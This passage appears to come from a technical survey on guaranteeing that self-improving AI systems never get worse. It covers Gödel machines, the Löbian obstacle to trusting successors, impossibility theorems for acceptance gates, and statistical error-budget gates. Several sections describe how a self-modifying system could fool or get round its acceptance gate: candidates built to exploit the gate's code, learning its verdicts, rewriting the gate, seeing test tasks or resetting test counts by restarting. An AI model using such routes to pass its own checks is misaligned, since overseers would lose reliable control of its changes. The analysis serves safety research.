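Cost explains why there are so few repeated runs. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. A SIFT run on Polyglot with o3-mini cost about $150, so ten would cost about $1,500. If five of those runs rejected every child scoring below its parent and five accepted such children, comparing them would test the effect of forbidding losses much more directly than any of the comparisons above.

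## Proving that each change helps

The test scores of self-editing agents depend partly on luck. A proof that a change helps would remove this problem, as long as its assumptions were true. The original Gödel machine makes a change only when it has such a proof.

### How the Gödel machine works

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a computer that starts with two programs. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for rewrites of the computer's software and for proofs that they are worth making. A rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

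The proofs start from axioms that people write into the machine beforehand. Besides the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, the axioms describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory
- the software the machine starts with
- what people know about the environment, which may be only a set of possible probability distributions
- the rewards for events and the costs of actions, including the cost of computing
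- the utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

The machine's software can contain a full description of itself without circularity, as programs that print their own code do.

The proof searcher tries out small programs that build proofs. They can add to a proof only by stating an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what is in the machine's memory, so they can't produce an invalid proof. The machine makes a rewrite when it has proved this target theorem for a time t in the near future:

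u(switch at time t) > u(don't switch at time t).

Here u is the expected utility of each choice. The theorem specifies a time because checking the proof takes time, and a rewrite that is useful now may not be useful later. Schmidhuber also allows a version with ≥, under which the machine accepts any rewrite that provably doesn't make things worse. The two versions resemble the "strictly better" and "never worse" forms of monotonic improvement, with u in place of C.

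The search is extremely slow. Suppose proof-building programs can use 10 different instructions. A program of 20 instructions then gets 1/10²⁰ of the running time, so a computer executing a billion steps a second needs over 3,000 years to run one step of it. Schmidhuber proves that his search has the best possible order of growth as problems get harder, but that result ignores constant factors such as 10²⁰. The machine can replace its proof searcher with a faster one, but the slow one has to find the first proof. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, a later overview of this work, notes that practical Gödel machines did not yet exist.

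### Whether it avoids local maxima

If the machine doesn't switch, it continues the search and makes any better rewrite that the searcher finds later. So a proof that switching is better than not switching also proves that it is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls this the global optimality theorem, and concludes that the machine's rewrites do not get stuck at local maxima.

For example, suppose a machine has 1,000 days left and earns 1 unit of reward a day. It finds a rewrite that would earn 3 a day but delete its proof searcher. If it waited, it would find a rewrite earning 5 a day after another 100 days. Switching now would earn 3,000 in total, while waiting would earn 100 + 900 × 5 = 4,600. The target theorem, that switching now is better than waiting, is therefore false, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it and won't switch. A gate that compared only daily earnings would accept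 the first rewrite, and the machine would never find the better one.

If the first rewrite kept the searcher, switching would earn 300 + 4,500 = 4,800, and the machine should accept it. Instead of calculating the total for either choice, the machine could prove that the rewrite earns 2 more a day at first and changes nothing later.

The machine can also replace its whole program in one rewrite. Every other program is therefore one step away, and there are no local maxima in the sense used earlier. The coding agent, for example, could adopt its new file format and new reader in the same rewrite.

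But a rewrite is "globally optimal" only compared with what the proof searcher would otherwise find, not with the best possible program. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. If it has no proof that the new format and reader work together, it stays at 50, like a system at a local maximum.

The theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can have false consequences. If an axiom states that the shops close at 8.30 when they actually close at 8, a machine could validly prove that it should go shopping at 8.15, even though the shops would be closed.

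### Present ability and future utility

The target theorem covers the rest of the machine's life, so the machine may accept a rewrite that makes it less capable for a while. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent earns 0.9 per round, while another earns 0.2 per round for 80 rounds and 1.0 after that. With 1,000 rounds left, the first would earn 900 and the second 936. A Gödel machine running the first agent should switch to the second if it can prove that the second will earn more in total, even though it will perform much worse for 80 rounds. With 500 rounds left, it should keep the first agent, which would earn 450 while the second would earn 436.

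In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a life of 100 years might spend 10 of them building faster hardware if it can prove that this will increase its total reward. In another, a task rewards only the endless repetition of one simple action, so the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and permanently lose intelligence.

So a Gödel machine doesn't satisfy the requirement if C measures present ability. Its proofs compare two possible futures from the same moment, whereas the requirement concerns how each version compares with the one before it. Its designers could build the requirement into the utility function, for example by giving no utility to any future in which a version in charge scores below its predecessor. They would then need to define the score formally, and the machine would have to prove that each rewrite meets the requirement.

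### Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber argues that destructive later rewrites are not a problem, because a proof that the first rewrite is useful must already take into account all the later rewrites it leads to. But those later rewrites will also depend on proofs, so to show that they will be good, the machine has to show that its future proofs can be trusted. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits how far it can do so.

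Let T be a formal system (a set of axioms and rules of inference) that is strong enough for arithmetic. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. In other words, T can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself.

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
2. Construct a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then φ", or □S → φ.
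3. If T proves S, it proves □S → φ. It also proves □S, because it can check its own proof of S. So it proves φ. T can follow this reasoning, and therefore proves □S → □φ.
4. Combining this with step 1, T proves □S → φ. But that is S, so T has proved S.
5. T can check that proof, so it proves □S. By step 4, it then proves φ.

If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, a system that proves □φ → φ also proves φ. A consistent system therefore can't prove that it will never prove a falsehood, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Nor can it prove that everything it proves is true.

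### Trusting a successor

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this result to self-modifying agents. They wanted agents that "tile", meaning that each approves a successor with the same safe properties, which can then approve a successor of its own. They called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing, unless it has a proof in a formal theory T that another action has at least as high an expected utility. If everything T proves is true, the agent never chooses an action with lower expected utility than the default.

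Suppose one of the agent's available actions is to replace itself with a successor that works in the same way. The agent knows that the successor will take either its default action or one it has proved to be at least as good. To conclude that the successor will do at least as well as its default, the agent needs to know that what the successor proves is true.

If the successor also uses T, the agent needs T to prove statements of the form □φ → φ, which say that if T proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every such φ, including that every action the successor could take is at least as good as its default. This could only be true if the default were the worst possible policy. If T is an ordinary trusted system, it doesn't prove this, so the agent can't justify even an obviously safe successor. A successor with a stronger system is no easier to trust, because it can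 prove everything T can and more.

Adding an axiom to T that the successor's proofs are true makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use what they call the procrastination paradox to show how such trust could go wrong. In their example, an agent's only goal is for someone to press a button at some point. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its successor will either press it or prove that it will get pressed later. The agent concludes that its goal will be met either way, so it does nothing. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

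The obstacle raises doubts about one of Schmidhuber's examples. He suggests that a machine could easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher is useful. But finding rewrites sooner is useful only if they are good, and the machine can't prove that they will be good merely from the fact that it will have proved them good, so it would need some other argument.

*New report* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a paper in which Fallenstein and Soares study the wider problem of reasoning about more intelligent successors, which they call Vingean reflection after the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent can't predict everything a more intelligent successor will do, so it has to rely on general facts about how the successor makes decisions.

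### Partial solutions

The simplest solution in Fallenstein and Soares's paper uses a countdown. T₀ is ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and each Tₙ₊₁ adds the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent using T₇ can trust a successor using T₆, which can trust one using T₅, and so on. But after seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in the same way.

A better solution is an endless sequence of systems in which each Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, so the agent never runs out of systems. Each system trusts the next only on statements that some property holds at every time, where a computer can check the property up to any given time. An example of such a property is "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world". The later systems can't simply be stronger versions of the earlier ones, because Löb's theorem would then apply again.

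Monotonic improvement can take this form if a computer can calculate the scores and simulate the environment, because the computer can then check that no version up to time ℓ scored below its predecessor. By contrast, no finite amount of checking can refute the claim that someone will press the button eventually, so the agent does not have to trust its successor's proofs of such claims.

Another approach is to limit what a successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting a new agent search for proofs but not act. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean keeping some parts of the code off limits.

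Other researchers change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes other logics that avoid the obstacle. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a technique called model polymorphism in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on open problems, this technique can solve both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but questions about self-trust remain.

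Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs may avoid the Löbian obstacle altogether. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their properties. But Fallenstein and Soares report that one earlier probabilistic system, designed to avoid the obstacle, suffered from almost the same procrastination paradox.

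The Löbian obstacle is less serious for monotonic improvement than for a Gödel machine. Suppose C scores each version only as it stands, and a fixed gate outside the system checks a proof that C(Aₙ₊₁) ≥ C(Aₙ). The proof then does not have to cover the decisions later versions make about their own successors. People must trust the gate's axioms, but the system does not have to prove that they are right. The obstacle returns if the system can rewrite the gate, or if C also scores what a version will later become.

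### Why no automatic gate is always right

Even a gate outside the system can't recognise every improvement. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat the incumbent, the candidate and the gate as programs. The gate must always halt and either accept or reject the candidate. The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

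Their first theorem is that no gate can be both, even for a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Suppose the incumbent outputs 0, and so scores 0. The candidate runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it.

| Gate's verdict | Candidate's output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | The gate has accepted a candidate that is no better |
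| Reject | 1 | The gate has rejected an improvement |

A candidate like this can exist because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can have access to its own code. The gate always halts, so the candidate halts too.

The theorem concerns strict improvement, but a similar argument covers the "never worse" form. In this version, the incumbent scores 1, and the same kind of candidate outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Accepting the candidate lowers the score, and rejecting it turns down a change that would have been no worse. So no gate that always halts can accept every harmless change and reject every harmful one.

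Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide any property of what programs compute, unless every program has the property or none does. For a fixed incumbent, "scores higher than the incumbent" is usually a property that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies. The new proof adds a specific candidate that uses the gate to make it give a wrong answer, much as a real system might exploit a test it can predict. The proof works for any score that depends only on a program's outputs and can take at least two comparable values.

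Schmidhuber had already considered Rice's theorem. He argued that the theorem's infinite range of inputs is irrelevant to a machine with a limited life, because such a machine will meet only a limited number of events. This is a good reply if the machine has to prove something only about those events, but it doesn't help a gate that has to check what a program would do if it could run forever.

The problem remains when a program only has to find one improvement instead of judging every candidate. In the second theorem, a search program receives the code of a generator that produces a list of candidates. It must return an improvement whenever the list contains one, and must never return anything else. Moser and colleagues construct a list in which the first candidate outputs 0 if the search returns it and 1 if it doesn't. All the others are copies of the incumbent, which scores 0. If the search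 returns the first candidate, it is wrong, because that candidate only matches the incumbent. If it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement in the list.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses 10 coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. Another program can run the gate on all 1,024 possible results of the tosses and take the majority answer. That program would always be right without using chance, which contradicts the first theorem. The same method works for any gate that halts however the coins land.

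Hiding the gate's code may stop a system from constructing a candidate that fools it, but such a candidate still exists. The system may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past verdicts or comments. If candidates can't depend on the gate, this trick fails. But Rice's theorem applies even when no one is trying to fool the gate, so an automatic gate still can't be right about every possible program.

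The theorems don't cover a gate that consults people, because such a gate isn't simply a program. That doesn't show that people would do better. They can't run a candidate forever either, and they may have no other way to find out what it would do.

### What time limits recover

The impossibility no longer holds when the score has a time limit. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within 1,000 steps, and there are 20 candidates. A search program can run the incumbent and every candidate for 1,000 steps each, then return the first candidate that scores higher. Moser and colleagues' third theorem shows that such a search always halts, returns only candidates that score higher than the incumbent, and finds one if the 20 contain one. The theorem also requires a time limit for generating the candidates. They have published computer-checked proofs of all three theorems.

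The trick from the first two theorems no longer works, because a candidate would have to run the whole search inside itself. The search takes more than 1,000 steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

The limits can vary from one incumbent to another, as long as the search can calculate them in advance. A system could therefore allow more time as its programs become more complex. But the score must not depend on anything a program does after the limit.

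Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment. They assume a fixed number of rounds, a finite set of actions and observations, and a time limit for each decision. The probabilities and rewards must be fractions that a computer can calculate exactly. The search can then list every possible history and compare the exact expected rewards. Without exact fractions, it may be impossible to decide whether two expected rewards are equal, so the gate could require a clear margin between them.

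Exact comparison is often impractical. With 10 possible observations in each of 20 rounds, there may be 10²⁰ histories to check. Developers therefore estimate the score from a sample of cases, which makes errors possible again. The guarantee also covers only the time-limited score, and Moser and colleagues show that the true score can fall while the time-limited score rises.

### What a proof-checking gate misses

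A gate can be sound simply by rejecting every change, or complete simply by accepting every change. Only soundness matters for monotonic improvement, because a gate that never accepts a loss satisfies the in-charge reading even if it rejects many good changes.

A proof-checking gate is a more useful way to get soundness. Each candidate comes with a proof that it is an improvement, and the gate accepts it only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof takes finite time, so the gate always halts. If the gate's axioms are true, no accepted change lowers the score that its proof covers.

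However, Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. By generating all possible proofs in turn, a computer can list every pair of programs for which there is a proof that the second is better, but no computer can list every pair in which the second is better. If the gate missed only a finite number of these pairs, adding them to the first list would complete it, which is impossible.

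With the simple score, the problem arises when the incumbent never halts. Suppose the candidate outputs 1. Running it proves that it scores 1, but proving that it is an improvement also requires proving that the incumbent will never output 1. No proof system can prove every true statement of this kind.

The infinite number of improvements the gate misses is a poor measure of how much progress it would prevent. If it misses one improvement, it may also miss endless variants that contain a useless extra line. The missed programs could be mostly strange ones that nobody would want, or they could include the most valuable ones. The theorems are about the worst case, and don't imply that a gate for a particular kind of program would make even one mistake. Programmers often prove useful facts about real programs, such as that a faster routine gives the same outputs as the old one, even though no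 method can do this for all programs.

Limiting the kinds of change a system may make can make these proofs easier. For example, if the system may only replace routines with faster equivalents, each proof can focus on one routine. But with fewer changes permitted, the system is more likely to reach a local maximum.

Proofs about the outside world are harder to rely on. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that they depend on assumed probabilities for what an agent will observe, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but think it suits reasoning about the source code of future versions. For example, it could be used to prove that a new file reader accepts every file the old one did, but it would be hard to prove that an agent will solve more of the software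 problems people bring to it next year.

The Darwin Gödel Machine mostly improved at solving problems like these, so requiring a proof that each change helped would probably have ruled out nearly all of its changes.

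## Testing each change: how much evidence a guarantee needs

A gate that relies on tests instead of proofs will sometimes accept a bad change, so it can guarantee monotonic improvement only in the weaker, probabilistic form. Developers can make these mistakes rarer by testing each candidate on more tasks. The number of tasks needed depends on whether they want to limit the chance of a mistake in one test or in the whole run.

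### Why a 5% error rate is not enough

Suppose a gate has a 5% chance of accepting a change that doesn't help. If the system tries 20 such changes and the errors are independent, the gate has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. After 100 such changes, that chance is 99.4%, and the gate will have accepted five on average. Some of these may do no harm, but the number of harmful changes the gate accepts will tend to grow with the number the system tries.

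Many self-editing systems use a looser rule and keep any change that raises the score on a small set of tasks. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, tested this rule on small language models. A separate model proposed edits to their prompts, and every edit was scored on the same 40 questions. No large improvement was available, but the models' answers varied between attempts, so the score often rose by luck. Between 13 and 21 edits passed per run. On 120 fresh questions, 72% to 100% of the accepted edits brought no improvement, and the smallest model ended up 4.9 points worse than it started.

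ZayxShawn's alternative works like a bet. The incumbent and the candidate answer the same questions, and the gate ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. The gate starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when only the candidate is right, and halves it when only the incumbent is right. The candidate takes over if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the candidate is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the gate checks the stake, whereas repeated checking with an ordinary test gives a useless candidate extra chances to pass.

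In the same experiment, the betting gate accepted less than one edit per run, and performance stayed about the same. ZayxShawn also planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would be a real improvement. The gate accepted the removal in all five runs and accepted no other edits. When the planted instruction was milder, performance rose by 14 points on average with the stricter betting gate and 18 with the looser rule.

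However, the 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so over 200 useless edits the gate could accept as many as ten on average. ZayxShawn tried a stricter rule that corrects for the number of tests, but rejected it because it sometimes missed the real improvement.

### Dividing an error budget

To guarantee a whole sequence, developers can set an error budget, which is the total probability of wrongly accepting a change, divided over all the changes ever tested. If the budget is a, one way to divide it is to give the nth test the error rate

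αₙ = 6a/(π²n²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... equals π²/6, so the rates add up to exactly a over an endless series of tests. The chance of at least one mistake can't exceed the sum of the chances of each mistake, so it is at most a. This holds even if the tests aren't independent.

With a = 0.05, the first test has an error rate of about 0.030 and the hundredth about 0.000003. In ZayxShawn's betting game, the hundredth candidate would need a stake of about 329,000 instead of 20, and at least 32 wins instead of 8. Rejected candidates also use up the budget, because each had a chance of passing by luck.

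If developers know they will run exactly 100 tests, they can give each one a rate of 0.0005. This makes the early tests stricter and the late ones easier to pass. A system that may keep improving indefinitely has no fixed number of tests, so its later tests must keep getting stricter.

### How many tasks that takes

For each task, let X be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, which lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality says that if the candidate is no better on average, the chance that N independent tasks show an average gain of g or more is at most e^(−Ng²/2). Setting this equal to the permitted error rate α gives

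N = 2 ln(1/α)/g².

For an observed gain of 2 points (g = 0.02), N is about 15,000 tasks at the 5% level and about 63,500 at the level used for the hundredth test.

The error rate allowed at the hundredth test is about 16,000 times lower than 5%, but the test needs only about four times as many tasks, because N depends on the logarithm of α. Each tenfold increase in the number of tests adds about 23,000 tasks to the next test. The size of the gain matters more, because halving it quadruples the number of tasks.

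Even so, these numbers are far larger than most experiments use. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored most of its agents on 60 tasks. By this formula, an agent would have to beat its parent by about 32 percentage points to pass at the 5% level, and by about 64 points to pass at the stricter level set for the eightieth test. The system gained 30 points in total on SWE-bench over 80 iterations.

The formula also assumes that the observed gain is exactly 2 points. A candidate whose true gain is 2 points will show a smaller gain about half the time, and will then fail. Giving it a 90% chance of passing raises the requirement to about 53,000 tasks at the 5% level and 129,000 at the hundredth test's level.

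Hoeffding's inequality requires so much evidence because it covers the worst case, in which the two versions give different results on every task. A small change usually leaves most results the same. If each result is either right or wrong, the gate can discard the tasks on which the versions agree and count wins and losses on the rest. A candidate that is no better should win at most half of these, so the gate can calculate how likely a fair coin would be to produce a record at least as good.

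Suppose that out of 400 tasks, the candidate gains 12 (3%) and loses 4 (1%), for a net gain of 2 percentage points. A fair coin flipped 16 times lands heads at least 12 times with probability 3.8%, so the candidate passes at the 5% level.

| Level of the test | Tasks for an observed 2-point gain (Hoeffding) | Tasks for a 90% chance of detecting a true 2-point gain (Hoeffding) | Tasks if the candidate gains 3% and loses 1% (coin test) |
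|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,000 | 53,000 | 400 |
| First in the budget (3.0%) | 17,500 | 57,000 | 500 |
| Hundredth in the budget (0.0003%) | 63,500 | 129,000 | 2,100 |

The saving is smaller when the versions disagree more often. If the candidate gains 16% of the tasks and loses 14%, verifying the improvement takes about 2,000 tasks at the 5% level and 15,000 at the hundredth test's level. The version in the earlier example, which gained 17 tasks out of 100 and lost 12, appears to improve by 5 points, but 29 flips of a fair coin would give at least 17 heads 23% of the time. Changes that cause few losses therefore take fewer tasks to verify and are less disruptive.

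### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combines an error budget with a self-improvement procedure. Its system replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a test and separates proposing changes from confirming them.

1. The system proposes changes by any method it likes, and may compare them on development tasks.
2. It chooses one candidate. The candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test are now fixed.
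3. The gate gives the test a number and sets aside its share of the error budget before seeing any results.
4. The gate compares the two versions on a fresh sample of tasks.
5. If the candidate passes, it takes over. If not, the incumbent stays, and the system doesn't get back that share of the budget.

The separation matters because the best of many candidates on the development tasks was probably partly lucky, and that luck doesn't carry over to a fresh sample. The system can also screen thousands of ideas without using any of the error budget, because only the confirmation tests count towards it.

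Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most the total budget. With a 5% budget, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement, and so the score of the version in charge never falls. This is the probabilistic form of monotonic improvement on the in-charge reading.

The proof assumes that the score and the mix of tasks stay the same throughout, and that the version that takes over is exactly the one that passed. It also assumes that the system cannot change the gate, see the confirmation tasks in advance or reset the count of tests by restarting. Even under these assumptions, the theorem does not guarantee any progress.

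In Soni's (2026) *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, developers write the acceptance tests for each new capability before anyone builds it, so the system can't choose a test that suits its change. They also give the checker deliberately broken models to confirm that it can reject them. In one experiment, a small model improved from 20% to 70% accuracy on questions it hadn't trained on. The gate rejected one candidate that had got worse and another that had only become more confident. A candidate could still pass by luck, so a long run of changes would still need an error budget.

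### What the error budget gained in experiments

Wu and colleagues first tried their method on a problem where they knew the true effect of every change. The system chose how finely to divide the range when estimating 36 integrals, and its score was the share of estimates close enough to the exact answer. They ran the experiment 2,000 times, with 40 proposed changes in each run.

| Rule for accepting a change | Runs with at least one false acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
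|---|---|---|---|
| Better on eight sampled tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Also passes a 5% test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Also passes a test within a 5% total budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Confirming each change on fresh tasks prevented the errors but took about eight or nine times as much testing. The error budget prevented no further errors here, because the ordinary 5% test produced none either.

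In a second set of simulations, some changes helped, some had no effect and some did harm. With the 5% test, between 3.4% and 4.0% of runs included at least one false acceptance. The error budget reduced this to 0.2% or less, but it rejected more useful changes, and the final score was lower in all four settings. In the setting with the smallest gains, where the chance of a good proposal stayed fixed, the system accepted 0.32 useful changes per run with the error budget, compared with 1.30 with the 5% test.

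Almost all the errors the budget prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect. Under the 5% test, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change in any setting. The "never worse" form of the requirement doesn't forbid changes with no effect, so in these simulations using the budget meant rejecting useful changes for very little extra protection. The result could differ in a system that proposes more harmful changes or runs for thousands of rounds instead of 40.

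Wu and colleagues also calculated how quickly a budget weakens the later tests. For a gain of 0.10 and at most 512 observations, the test they used in these simulations would detect the improvement 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level the budget sets for the tenth test. A better test could raise that 4.6%, but to no more than 14.6% with 512 observations.

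There has been only one short trial with real learning. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier, then continued the training at several lower learning rates, which control how much the weights change at each step. They compared the best resulting model with its parent on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The new model was right where its parent was wrong 3,941 times, and wrong where its parent was right 954 times, so it replaced its parent. The next candidate had looked 0.4 points better on the development images, but the gate rejected it because it was right on only 401 images that the current model got wrong, and wrong on 405 that the current model got right.

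Both comparisons drew from the same pool of about 50,000 images. Reusing a pool is valid if the gate draws a new random sample after the candidate is fixed, but the guarantee covers only performance on that pool. A system that learned the pool's quirks could keep passing without improving elsewhere. Developers can therefore get the 63,500 tasks they need by drawing repeatedly from a smaller set, if they accept this narrower guarantee.

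Two decisions are too few to check whether the error rate is right. The current version of the paper also reports older results from longer training runs, but Wu and colleagues no longer count them as certified improvements.

### Changes that make no difference

Changes that leave performance the same are a particular problem for a statistical gate. Some improvements can be reached without a loss only through such changes, like the coding agent's reader for both file formats. But no finite sample can reliably distinguish a change with no effect from one that does very slight harm. A gate that requires evidence of improvement will reject nearly all of both kinds.

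The gate could instead accept any change that is probably not worse by more than some small amount. Sengupta (2026) describes such a gate, built on the Statistical Gödel Machine, in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*. But with such a gate, small losses can add up, as they do when overseers ignore every one-point fall. Wu and colleagues point to research on updates to medical prediction software, where this gradual decline is known as bio-creep. The remedy is again a capability floor, which an older approved version can set.

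Sengupta's gate also includes a correction designed to account for how an accepted change alters the tasks and data the system later receives. He doesn't prove that the corrected gate remains safe in a system that generates its own changes, and he left it out of his live coding experiments because it took too long to run.

### Weighing gains against possible losses

When an agent edits itself to fix its failures, developers naturally test it on the tasks it used to fail, but the change may also make it worse at tasks it used to solve. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out how much improvement on the failed tasks is enough to outweigh that risk. A harness is everything around the language model that the agent can edit, such as its prompts, code and tools.

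Let Z be the share of tasks the incumbent fails, and let L be the improvement on those tasks, measured as a share of all tasks. Let δ be the largest average change, up or down, that the developers allow on the tasks it already solves. The candidate is better overall if

L > (1 − Z)δ.

Suppose the incumbent fails 40% of its tasks and the candidate solves 15% of those, so L is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. If performance on the other tasks changes by at most 5 points on average, the largest possible loss is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the candidate is at least 3 points better overall. If the allowed change were 12 points, the possible loss would be 0.072, more than L, and the condition would fail, although the candidate might still be an improvement.

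Nobody knows the true values, so Cai and colleagues propose a rule based on estimates, called Two-Gate validation. The measured improvement on failed tasks must reach a set minimum, and the measured change on the other tasks must stay within the limit. The gain left after subtracting the largest allowed loss and possible measurement errors must also be positive. If the error rates of all the tests add up to at most 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the agent's total improvement is at least the sum of these remaining gains.

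This rule stops accepting improvements once the agent is good enough. If each task is either right or wrong and the allowed change is 5 points, no candidate can pass once the incumbent solves about 95% of the tasks, even with perfect measurement. Fixing every remaining failure would gain less than 5 points, while the rule assumes that the candidate might lose almost that much elsewhere.

Cai and colleagues avoid this ceiling with another rule, Measured-margin validation, which subtracts the candidate's measured losses (with a margin for error) instead of the largest loss allowed. A candidate that damages nothing can then pass with a much smaller gain. But as the agent nears a perfect score, the remaining gains shrink and take more evidence to confirm. In the worst case, halving the remaining gap at least doubles the expected number of test runs, whatever rule the gate uses.

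Their experiment shows how many good changes a small test can miss. A language model produced 288 modified versions of an agent for data-science programming, and the gate tested them on 48 tasks in each of four settings and accepted two. On separate tasks, about a third of the 288 appeared to meet the 5-point target for improvement. These estimates were uncertain, but Cai and colleagues ran more tests on three rejected candidates and confirmed that one was at least 5.5 points better on those tasks. In the gate's test, this candidate's improvement on failed tasks was worth an estimated 14.6 points, but with so few tasks the test could establish only 3.8, which was below the target.

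### Whether improvement can continue without limit

If each test is stricter than the last, the gate may eventually stop accepting any changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies this problem for gates meant to keep out unsafe changes. It is a single-author preprint about safety rather than capability, but the mathematics applies to any gate that sorts changes into good and bad.

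Scrivens's gate classifies a change as safe or unsafe based on some of its measurable features. Safe and unsafe changes have overlapping features, so a gate that accepts any safe changes must also accept some unsafe ones. Scrivens proves that the gate can't keep its total risk finite and still accept an unlimited number of safe changes if the permitted error rate falls as 1/nᵖ with p greater than 1, as it does in the schedule 6a/(π²n²).

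Suppose, for example, that the features reduce to one number that follows a bell curve for each kind of change, with the two averages one standard deviation apart. With that schedule and a = 0.05, even the best possible gate would accept fewer than one good change on average, however many it tested.

The theorem doesn't cover schedules that fall more slowly, such as one proportional to 1/(n ln²n), which may allow unlimited improvement. For a fixed number of steps, Scrivens calculates a ceiling that applies to every schedule. With a million steps and a total risk of 1, meaning one false acceptance on average if every change were unsafe, the best schedule gives each test an error rate of one in a million. With the same bell curves, the gate then accepts a safe change with probability 0.000087, or about 87 improvements if every change is safe. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a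 gate that verifies safety directly, which corresponds to accepting half of all safe changes. With a total risk of 0.05 instead of 1, the classifying gate would accept only about 8.

This result depends on Scrivens's gate getting a fixed amount of information about each change. When a gate tests capability, developers can often give it more information by running more tasks. If the measured feature is an average score, the gap between good and bad changes, in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of tasks. About 23 times as many tasks would widen the gap from 1 to 4.75, and the gate could then accept half of the good changes at an error rate of one in a million.

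The limit does apply when the evidence for each change is capped. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for their own method. If each test uses at most a fixed number of right-or-wrong comparisons, then with probability 1 the system accepts only finitely many changes, however long it runs. Their proof doesn't give a useful estimate of when the changes stop, because its upper bound for 512 comparisons is astronomically large. In practice, the gains may become too small to detect long before then.

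Scrivens's alternative gate is also less useful for capability than the figure of 500,000 suggests. It starts from a version known to be safe by some margin, calculates a distance the weights can move without using up that margin, and accepts any change within that distance. He tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, and defined "safe" as having less than twice the original perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. All 50 changes he sampled within the distance were safe, although his calculation relied on an estimated limit on how fast perplexity can change.

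This gate would accept a change that raised perplexity from 16 to 20, which makes the model worse at predicting text. It therefore guarantees a minimum level of capability but not monotonic improvement. Every accepted version also stays close to the original, so even 500,000 accepted changes might bring little progress unless someone verified a new starting point along the way.

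## Losses that the test does not see

Even a gate that never makes a statistical error protects only what its score measures. Yampolskiy worries about bugs that don't hurt a system's performance. They are very hard to detect, so they could build up over the generations until the system malfunctions, misjudges its successors or breaks down completely. He compares this to mutations accumulating in living things.

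Yampolskiy gives no numbers, but a calculation shows how faults that are harmless separately could become dangerous together. Suppose each pair of faults has a 1% chance of causing a failure. Five faults form 10 pairs, so the chance of a failure is about 10%. With ten faults there are 45 pairs and the chance is 36%, and with twenty there are 190 pairs and the chance is 85%. The score would stay the same until a change added a fault that caused a failure in combination with an earlier one. Undoing that change would restore the score, but the earlier faults would remain.

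### Slow answers traded for fast ones

A system can also get worse at every step while its score rises at every step. Moser and colleagues prove this for a gate with a time limit, the kind of limit that exempts a gate from their impossibility theorems.

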